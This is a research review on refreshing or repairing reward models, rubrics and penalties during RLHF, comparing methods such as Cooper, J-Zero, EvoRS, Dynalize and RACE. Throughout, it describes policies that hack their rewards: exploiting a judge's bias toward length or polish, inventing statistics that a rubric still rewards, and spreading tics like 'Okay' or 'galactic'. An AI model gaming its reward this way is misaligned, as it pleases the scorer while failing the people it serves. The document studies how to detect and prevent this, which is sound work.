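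## Whether updating the judge during training keeps the scores together

If the scores diverge because the policy has moved to answers that a fixed judge misgrades, an obvious remedy is to keep training the judge. Collecting more labels at the start is not a full substitute. Ackermann and colleagues point out that a reward model's best fit depends on which answers it is trained on, so even unlimited comparisons of the starting policy's answers and unlimited training may never bring the policy to the optimum.

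In several recent experiments, policies trained with updated judges did better than policies trained with fixed ones. But most of the updates also added new information, such as an answer key or judgements from a stronger language model, so it is hard to tell whether the improvement came from the updating or from the new information.

### What repeated retraining should gain

Gao and colleagues used their formula for the gold reward to predict the effect of retraining. Suppose a run covers a total distance d, measured as the square root of KL divergence, in k equal rounds. Before each round, the trainer collects fresh comparisons and fits a new reward model. Each round then follows its own curve over a distance of d/k, and the gains add up:

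R(d) = k × (d/k) × (α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

Retraining therefore adds βd log k to the gold reward. In the earlier example, with α = 1 and β = 0.4, the gold reward peaked at d = 4.5 with a single reward model. Covering the same distance in four rounds would add 0.4 × 4.5 × log 4, or about 2.5.

| Rounds | Distance per round | Predicted gold reward at d = 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.50 | 1.79 |
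| 2 | 2.25 | 3.04 |
| 4 | 1.13 | 4.29 |
| 8 | 0.56 | 5.54 |

With four rounds, the peak also occurs at a value of d four times as large. At d = 12.2, where the gains from using a single reward model had all disappeared, the formula predicts a gold reward of about 6.8.

These figures are probably too optimistic. Each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same 1.25, so the predicted reward grows without limit. Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail above some number of rounds, because it breaks down over very short distances. They also assume that α and β stay the same in every round and that distances add up across rounds. The first assumption may not hold if the policy's answers become more alike and harder to rank, which would make each new reward model less accurate than the last. The second fails if a later round reverses some of an earlier round's changes.

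The formula also ignores how many labels retraining needs. Four rounds of 90,000 comparisons require 360,000 in total. If only 90,000 are available for all four rounds, each reward model will be worse and β will probably be higher. Finally, retraining doesn't reduce the part of the shortfall that α captures, such as the effect of random noise in the scores.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated retraining directly, with a gold reward model in place of people. It found that overoptimisation shrank from round to round as the reward models came closer to the gold model, but never disappeared, and that the improvements began to level off after three rounds. The formula predicts some levelling off, as in the example, where the second round adds 1.25, the third 0.73 and the fourth 0.52. Restarting from the base policy in every round was the most robust procedure,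 although it limited how far the policy could improve. The formula does not cover that procedure, because a policy that restarts does not accumulate distance.

Adapting the existing reward model takes fewer resources. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) starts with a reward model trained on older preference data and keeps adapting it to the current policy's answers during PPO. The true reward rose faster than with a fixed reward model, and the policy did better on a separate evaluation set. This suggests that the fixed model did worse in that experiment at least partly because the policy's answers were unfamiliar to it.

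### How the policy shapes its judge's training data

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that when the reward model and the policy train together, the policy influences the data that the reward model learns from, and errors can accumulate.

Suppose a judge scores long answers too high and short ones too low. Training then makes the policy write long answers. When people compare those answers, they can mark down the padded ones, and updating the judge on their labels can correct the first error. But the policy has stopped writing short answers, so the new comparisons include none, and the judge may keep scoring them too low. New labels are therefore better at correcting overrated answers than underrated ones. Adding some answers from earlier policies or other models to each round of labelling would reduce this risk.

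The timing of the updates also matters. If the trainer collects labels too often, much of the information in each batch is wasted. If it collects them too rarely, the policy reaches answers that the reward model cannot score reliably. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that this unreliable scoring is hard to detect without labelled examples of the kinds of answers the policy is now writing. It suggests monitoring the KL divergence or how much several reward models disagree with one another.

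The risk is greater when the labels also come from the training loop itself. In SCORE, for example, a judge rewarded for consistency learned to choose superficial criteria when it trained without the writer. The source of the corrections is therefore the most useful thing to compare across methods.

### Correcting the reward model with an answer key

*Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) used the most reliable source. Its 1.5-billion-parameter reward model reads a mathematics problem, the reference answer and the policy's solution. A rule-based checker also compares final answers with the reference, but it often fails to recognise a right answer in an unusual format. On one benchmark, 345 of the 360 answers the checker accepted were right, but it rejected 204 of the 549 right answers.

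Cooper uses the checker only to update the reward model. At each training step, the procedure for one problem is as follows:

1. The policy writes 16 solutions, and the reward model's scores train the policy through GRPO.
2. The trainer picks at random one solution that the checker accepts.
3. Another language model rewrites this solution so that it reaches a wrong answer, and tries again if the checker still accepts it.
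4. The reward model trains to score the original above the rewritten version.

The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Reward used in training | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 54.9 | 38.5 |
| Fixed reward model | 38.9 | 24.8 |
| Updated reward model | 58.0 | 42.7 |
| Rule-based checker alone | 57.5 | 42.2 |

With the fixed reward model, the Qwen policy's accuracy began to collapse around step 120, while its training reward jumped to nearly 1. With the updated reward model, the reward stayed near 0.5 and accuracy kept improving.

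This is strong evidence that the updates prevented a collapse in this setting. But the checker alone trained the policy almost as well, and the half-point difference could easily be noise. The updates therefore made the reward model about as useful as the checker that corrected it, but required training a second model. The method would be more valuable if a reward model corrected on checkable problems also stayed reliable on problems the checker cannot mark, but Hong and colleagues did not test this.

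It is also unclear why the updates worked. The wrong solutions in the training pairs come from the other language model, so the policy's own overrated answers never appear as examples of what to reject. Training on the pairs may make the reward model give more weight to the final answer, or any regular change to the reward model may make it harder to exploit. A run that kept updating the reward model on its original training data would help distinguish these explanations.

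The Qwen policy finished 19 points higher with updates to the reward model during training, but the reward model's accuracy on a fixed benchmark stayed close to 89.7% throughout the run. That benchmark alone would not have shown the benefit of the updates.

### A judge suited to the current policy

*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) centres on the same distinction between benchmark accuracy and usefulness in training. The method trains three models in turn. A challenger writes tasks and gets more reward when the judge gives the answers low scores. A solver answers the tasks and gets more reward when the scores are high. The judge, an existing reward model with 8 billion parameters, then trains on pairs of new answers.

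Chu and colleagues label these pairs without human judgements or an answer key, by assuming that one answer is better because of how it was produced. In half of the pairs, they prefer the solver's answer to the challenger's, since only the solver trains to answer well. In the other half, they prefer an answer assembled from solved subtasks to one that the solver wrote in a single attempt. The labels do not depend on the judge's scores, so the judge's mistakes do not feed directly into its training.

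The assumptions were sometimes wrong. Chu and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.8 to compare the answers. In the first round, it agreed with 87.9% of the first kind of label but only 21.1% of the second. With equal numbers of each, it agreed with about 55% of the labels overall, little better than chance. Its agreement later fell to about 66% for the first kind and rose to between 70% and 80% for the second.

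Updating the judge still seemed to help. The next table compares versions of the method with a fixed judge and an updated one, using a 4-billion-parameter solver. The first score averages benchmarks of mathematics, general reasoning and instruction following. The second averages three benchmarks of open-ended requests, which other language models grade.

| Judge | Checkable tasks | Open-ended tasks |
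|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, fixed | 52.7 | 16.4 |
| 8 billion parameters, updated | 54.4 | 20.8 |
| 3 billion parameters, fixed | 52.1 | 19.6 |
| 3 billion parameters, updated | 52.6 | 22.3 |

With the 8-billion-parameter judge, the solver trained with a fixed judge and the one trained with an updated judge improved together for three rounds. The solver with the fixed judge then levelled off, while the other kept improving through round ten. Chu and colleagues conclude that the solver had reached the limit of what the fixed judge could distinguish.

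That fits the curves, but the table gives some reason for caution. On open-ended tasks, replacing the large fixed judge with a smaller fixed one raised the score by 3.2 points, compared with 4.4 points from updating the large one. If the judge's size limited the solver, the smaller judge should have done worse. The choice of starting judge may matter nearly as much as updating it. The full method also added much less with a Llama solver that had already learned to follow instructions, only 1.9 points on checkable tasks and 0.4 on open-ended ones.

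Over the ten rounds, the judge's accuracy on the RM-Bench benchmark rose from 92.61% to 93.95%. Accuracy improved only on hard pairs, in which the worse answer has the more elaborate style, rising from 85.1% to 89.9%. It did not change on normal pairs, and it fell slightly, from 97.4% to 96.7%, on easy pairs, in which the better answer has the more elaborate style.

Chu and colleagues say they did not aim to raise benchmark accuracy. The judge has to rank the latest solver's answers, whereas the benchmark's answers stay the same. Because a strong solver rarely writes an obviously bad answer, the ability to spot one becomes less useful, while a bias toward polished style becomes more harmful because the solver can learn to exploit it. A judge could therefore lose a little accuracy on easy pairs and still become better at training the solver.

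### Changing how the scores are computed

A trainer can also leave the judge's weights alone and change what it checks or how its verdicts are turned into a reward. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *EvoRS*, argue that changing the criteria alone is often not enough. Suppose a rubric averages scores out of 10 on six criteria. An honest answer gets 7 on each. Another answer invents its statistics and gets 1 for accuracy but 9 on the other five criteria, so it averages 7.7 and beats the honest answer. If the rubric instead averaged only the other five criteria and subtracted 3 points for invented evidence, the second answer would score 6 and the honest one would still score 7.

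EvoRS can change the criteria, how each one is scored and how the scores are combined. Every five training steps, a language-model agent reads the policy's recent answers and their scores, looks for a fault in the reward, and proposes several repairs. The system tests each repair on the same answers and adopts one only if it corrects the fault without disturbing the scores of sound answers or making the scores too similar for the policy to learn from.

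Li and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on writing and role-play. Their cleanest comparison is between EvoRS and a fixed rubric that gives a single overall score, because EvoRS starts from the same reward. Three language models not used to compute the training rewards graded the finished policies.

| Reward used in training | Writing | Role-play |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 54.9 | 60.9 |
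| Fixed rubric | 56.3 | 59.9 |
| EvoRS, changing only the criteria | 56.6 | 61.2 |
| EvoRS, full method | 57.0 | 65.7 |
| Final EvoRS reward, used from the start | 56.3 | 60.6 |

On writing, the trained policies differ by less than a point. On role-play, the full method gained 4.8 points, while training with the fixed rubric made the policy slightly worse.

The last row shows that using the final reward from the start worked no better on role-play than no training at all, even though that reward contained the repairs the agent had kept. If the benefit came only from ending up with a better reward, this should have worked at least as well as changing the reward during training. The order of the changes therefore seems to matter. One reason may be that the final reward suited the answers of a policy late in training and could not guide an early one. Li and colleagues conclude that no comprehensive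 fixed reward can replace one that changes, but a test of a single fixed reward cannot show that.

### Adding penalties for the flaws a policy finds

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, keep the original reward model and subtract points for specific faults. In their method, Dynalize,

reward = reward-model score − 0.5 × number of penalties that apply

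Every five training steps, the language model GLM 5.2 reads 32 recent answers with their scores. It looks for recurring faults in the answers that the reward model scores highly, and can add one penalty at a time. A smaller model checks every new answer against the current list of penalties. The system drops a penalty once none of the sampled answers triggers it.

A 35-billion-parameter policy was trained for 200 steps on counselling conversations and on short stories. The counselling benchmark gives scores from 1 to 6, and the writing benchmark gives scores from 0 to 100.

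| | Reward model alone | With evolving penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Counselling, best checkpoint | 3.69 | 3.92 |
| Counselling, step 200 | 3.37 | 3.80 |
| Writing, best checkpoint | 58.9 | 62.1 |
| Writing, step 200 | 54.8 | 60.5 |

Without penalties, about 60% of the counselling replies eventually began with "Okay", and nearly every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. With penalties, "Okay" spread in the same way until a penalty covered it. The method can therefore limit a flaw only after the policy has begun to exploit it. Both policies scored lower at step 200 than at their best, though the drop was much smaller with penalties.

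Baldo and colleagues then tried to repair the reward model itself. They built about 15,000 pairs in which the worse answer showed one of the discovered flaws, added them to the original 30,000 or so, and trained a new reward model. In a new run with this model, the counselling score again rose and then fell while the proxy reward kept rising, and the flaws in the policy's answers were mostly different from those discovered earlier.

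This result suggests that one update should not be expected to be enough. The repair may have been weaker than it could have been, because the preferred answer in each pair had to score well under the old reward model, so any unnoticed flaw could pass into the new one. The experiment also replaced the reward model only once, before a new run, so it does not rule out that repeated updates during a run could work.

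### Rubrics that the policy's own model writes

*Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes RACE, the method that uses the least outside information. The same 8-billion-parameter model answers prompts and writes the rubrics, and a fixed 1.7-billion-parameter judge applies them.

RACE updates the rubrics when they stop distinguishing between answers. If the answers to a prompt differ in wording or meaning but get nearly the same score, the system stores the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. Once enough prompts have uniformly high scores, it pauses the training of answers and trains the model to write rubrics that separate the stored pairs more clearly. With m for the judge's score for the first answer minus its score for the second, a new rubric earns

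m under the new rubric / max(|m under the old rubric|, 0.05)

with limits of −1 and 1. Suppose the old rubric gave two answers 0.82 and 0.80. A new rubric that gives the first answer a lead of 0.05 earns the full reward of 1. One that gives the second answer the same lead earns −1, even if the second answer is really better. The old rubric's order acts as the label, although RACE selects these pairs precisely because the old rubric could hardly tell them apart. New rubrics can thus make the judge more decisive without making it more accurate.

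The trained policy nevertheless averaged 73.0 on eight benchmarks of mathematics, code, reasoning and knowledge, compared with 71.1 for the best policy trained with fixed rubrics and 71.3 for one trained with rubrics that changed on a fixed schedule. These benchmarks have answer keys, so the gain does not depend on a judge's scores. But Chen and colleagues took the baseline results from earlier reports and did not include the starting policy's score, so it is hard to say how much any of the methods improved that policy.

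An accurate reward model can still produce a weak policy. A Skywork reward model scored 86.4 on RewardBench 2, compared with 49.2 for the judge with RACE's rubrics, but the policy trained on the Skywork model's scores averaged only 63.5.

### What corrects each judge

The methods below are ordered roughly by how much outside information corrects the judge during training. The scores come from different tests, so they can be compared only within a row.

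| Method | What changes | What corrects it | Result with a fixed judge or reward | Result with updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooper | Reward model's weights | An answer key | 38.9 | 58.0 |
| Dynalize | Penalties | A separate language model's reading of the answers | 3.37 | 3.80 |
| EvoRS | Criteria, scoring methods and their combination | A language-model agent's diagnosis, tested on recent answers | 59.9 | 65.7 |
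| J-Zero | Reward model's weights | Assumptions about which answer is better | 16.4 | 20.8 |
| RACE | Rubrics | The old rubric's ranking | 71.1 | 73.0 |

Cooper shows the largest difference, mainly because its fixed reward model failed so badly. The tasks, policies and baselines all differ, so the table does not show that more outside information produces larger gains. SPARK also takes its judging labels from an answer key, but it does not belong beside Cooper because its judge's verdicts are never used to train the answers.

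What can go wrong depends most on whether the judge gets outside information. An answer key can show that a judge has ranked two answers in the wrong order. RACE has nothing that can show this. J-Zero falls in between, because its labels don't depend on the judge's opinion, but a wrong assumption can still mislead the judge for several rounds.

### Whether the gains survive an outside judge

Most of the gains remain when a model that took no part in training grades the answers. The clearest test is the counselling experiment, because GLM 5.2 both wrote the penalties and graded the finished policies. Baldo and colleagues had two other models, Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, grade the same conversations. Averaged over the late checkpoints, GLM 5.2 put the policy trained with penalties ahead by 0.45 points, Kimi-K3 by 0.46 and DeepSeek by 0.64. The advantage therefore does not come only from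 GLM 5.2 giving higher grades to answers that follow its own rules. However, GLM 5.2 also played the patient in those conversations, and it was the only grader for the stories.

The role-play gain in EvoRS also held under all three outside judges, and J-Zero's open-ended scores came from models other than its training judge. For RACE, Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.4 apply the rubrics in place of the small judge. GPT-5.4 scored 65.7 on RewardBench 2 with RACE's rubrics and 63.4 with those from the fixed schedule, so the better rubrics also helped a judge that had not shaped them.

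This is good evidence that the updates did more than teach each policy to please one particular judge, but weaker evidence that people would prefer the answers. Language models from different developers often make the same mistakes, as Kohli's panel of nine did, and an agent that repairs a reward will miss any flaw that it shares with the graders. Only the results on mathematics and other tasks with answer keys avoid this problem.

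### An experiment at equal label cost

The methods so far differ both in how often they update the judge and in how much information they give it. An experiment could separate these two effects by holding the information constant. For example, a trainer with 40,000 trusted comparisons could train the same starting policy under four conditions, with the same prompts and number of steps.

| Judge | Use of the 40,000 labels | Updates during the run |
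|---|---|---|
| Fixed | All on the starting policy's answers | None |
| Refreshed | 10,000 at the start and 10,000 at each of three later points | On the policy's current answers |
| Self-updated | All on the starting policy's answers | At the same three points, on current answers that the judge labels itself |
| Retrained on old labels | All on the starting policy's answers | At the same three points, with a new random seed |

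If only the refreshed judge beats the fixed one, the benefit comes from trusted labels on new answers. If the self-updated judge does as well as the refreshed one, adapting to those answers is enough without new labels. If retraining on the old labels also works, the new answers are unnecessary, and the benefit comes from changing the judge's errors before the policy can fully exploit them.

A first version could use tasks with an exact gold reward, like those Singhal and colleagues used, where labels are free and the true score is always known. A second could use open-ended requests and have people who supplied none of the training labels compare the final answers. Every run should continue well past the point where the policy trained with the fixed judge peaks, and the researchers should publish whole curves from several seeds instead of stopping at each run's best checkpoint, as Chu and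 colleagues did.

Varying the number of rounds while keeping the total at 40,000 labels would also test the formula from Gao and colleagues. The formula predicts the same gain each time the number of rounds doubles, but each round would have fewer labels. With 20 rounds, each would have only 2,000, and their reward models did little better than chance below about that level. If each reward model learned only from its own round's labels, the gold reward should therefore peak at fewer than 20 rounds, and trainers could use the location of that peak to decide how often to update.

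The researchers should also keep a set of labelled answers from the starting policy and test each judge on it throughout the run. If an updated judge gets better on current answers but worse on these older ones, it may be losing the ability to recognise good answers that the policy no longer writes.
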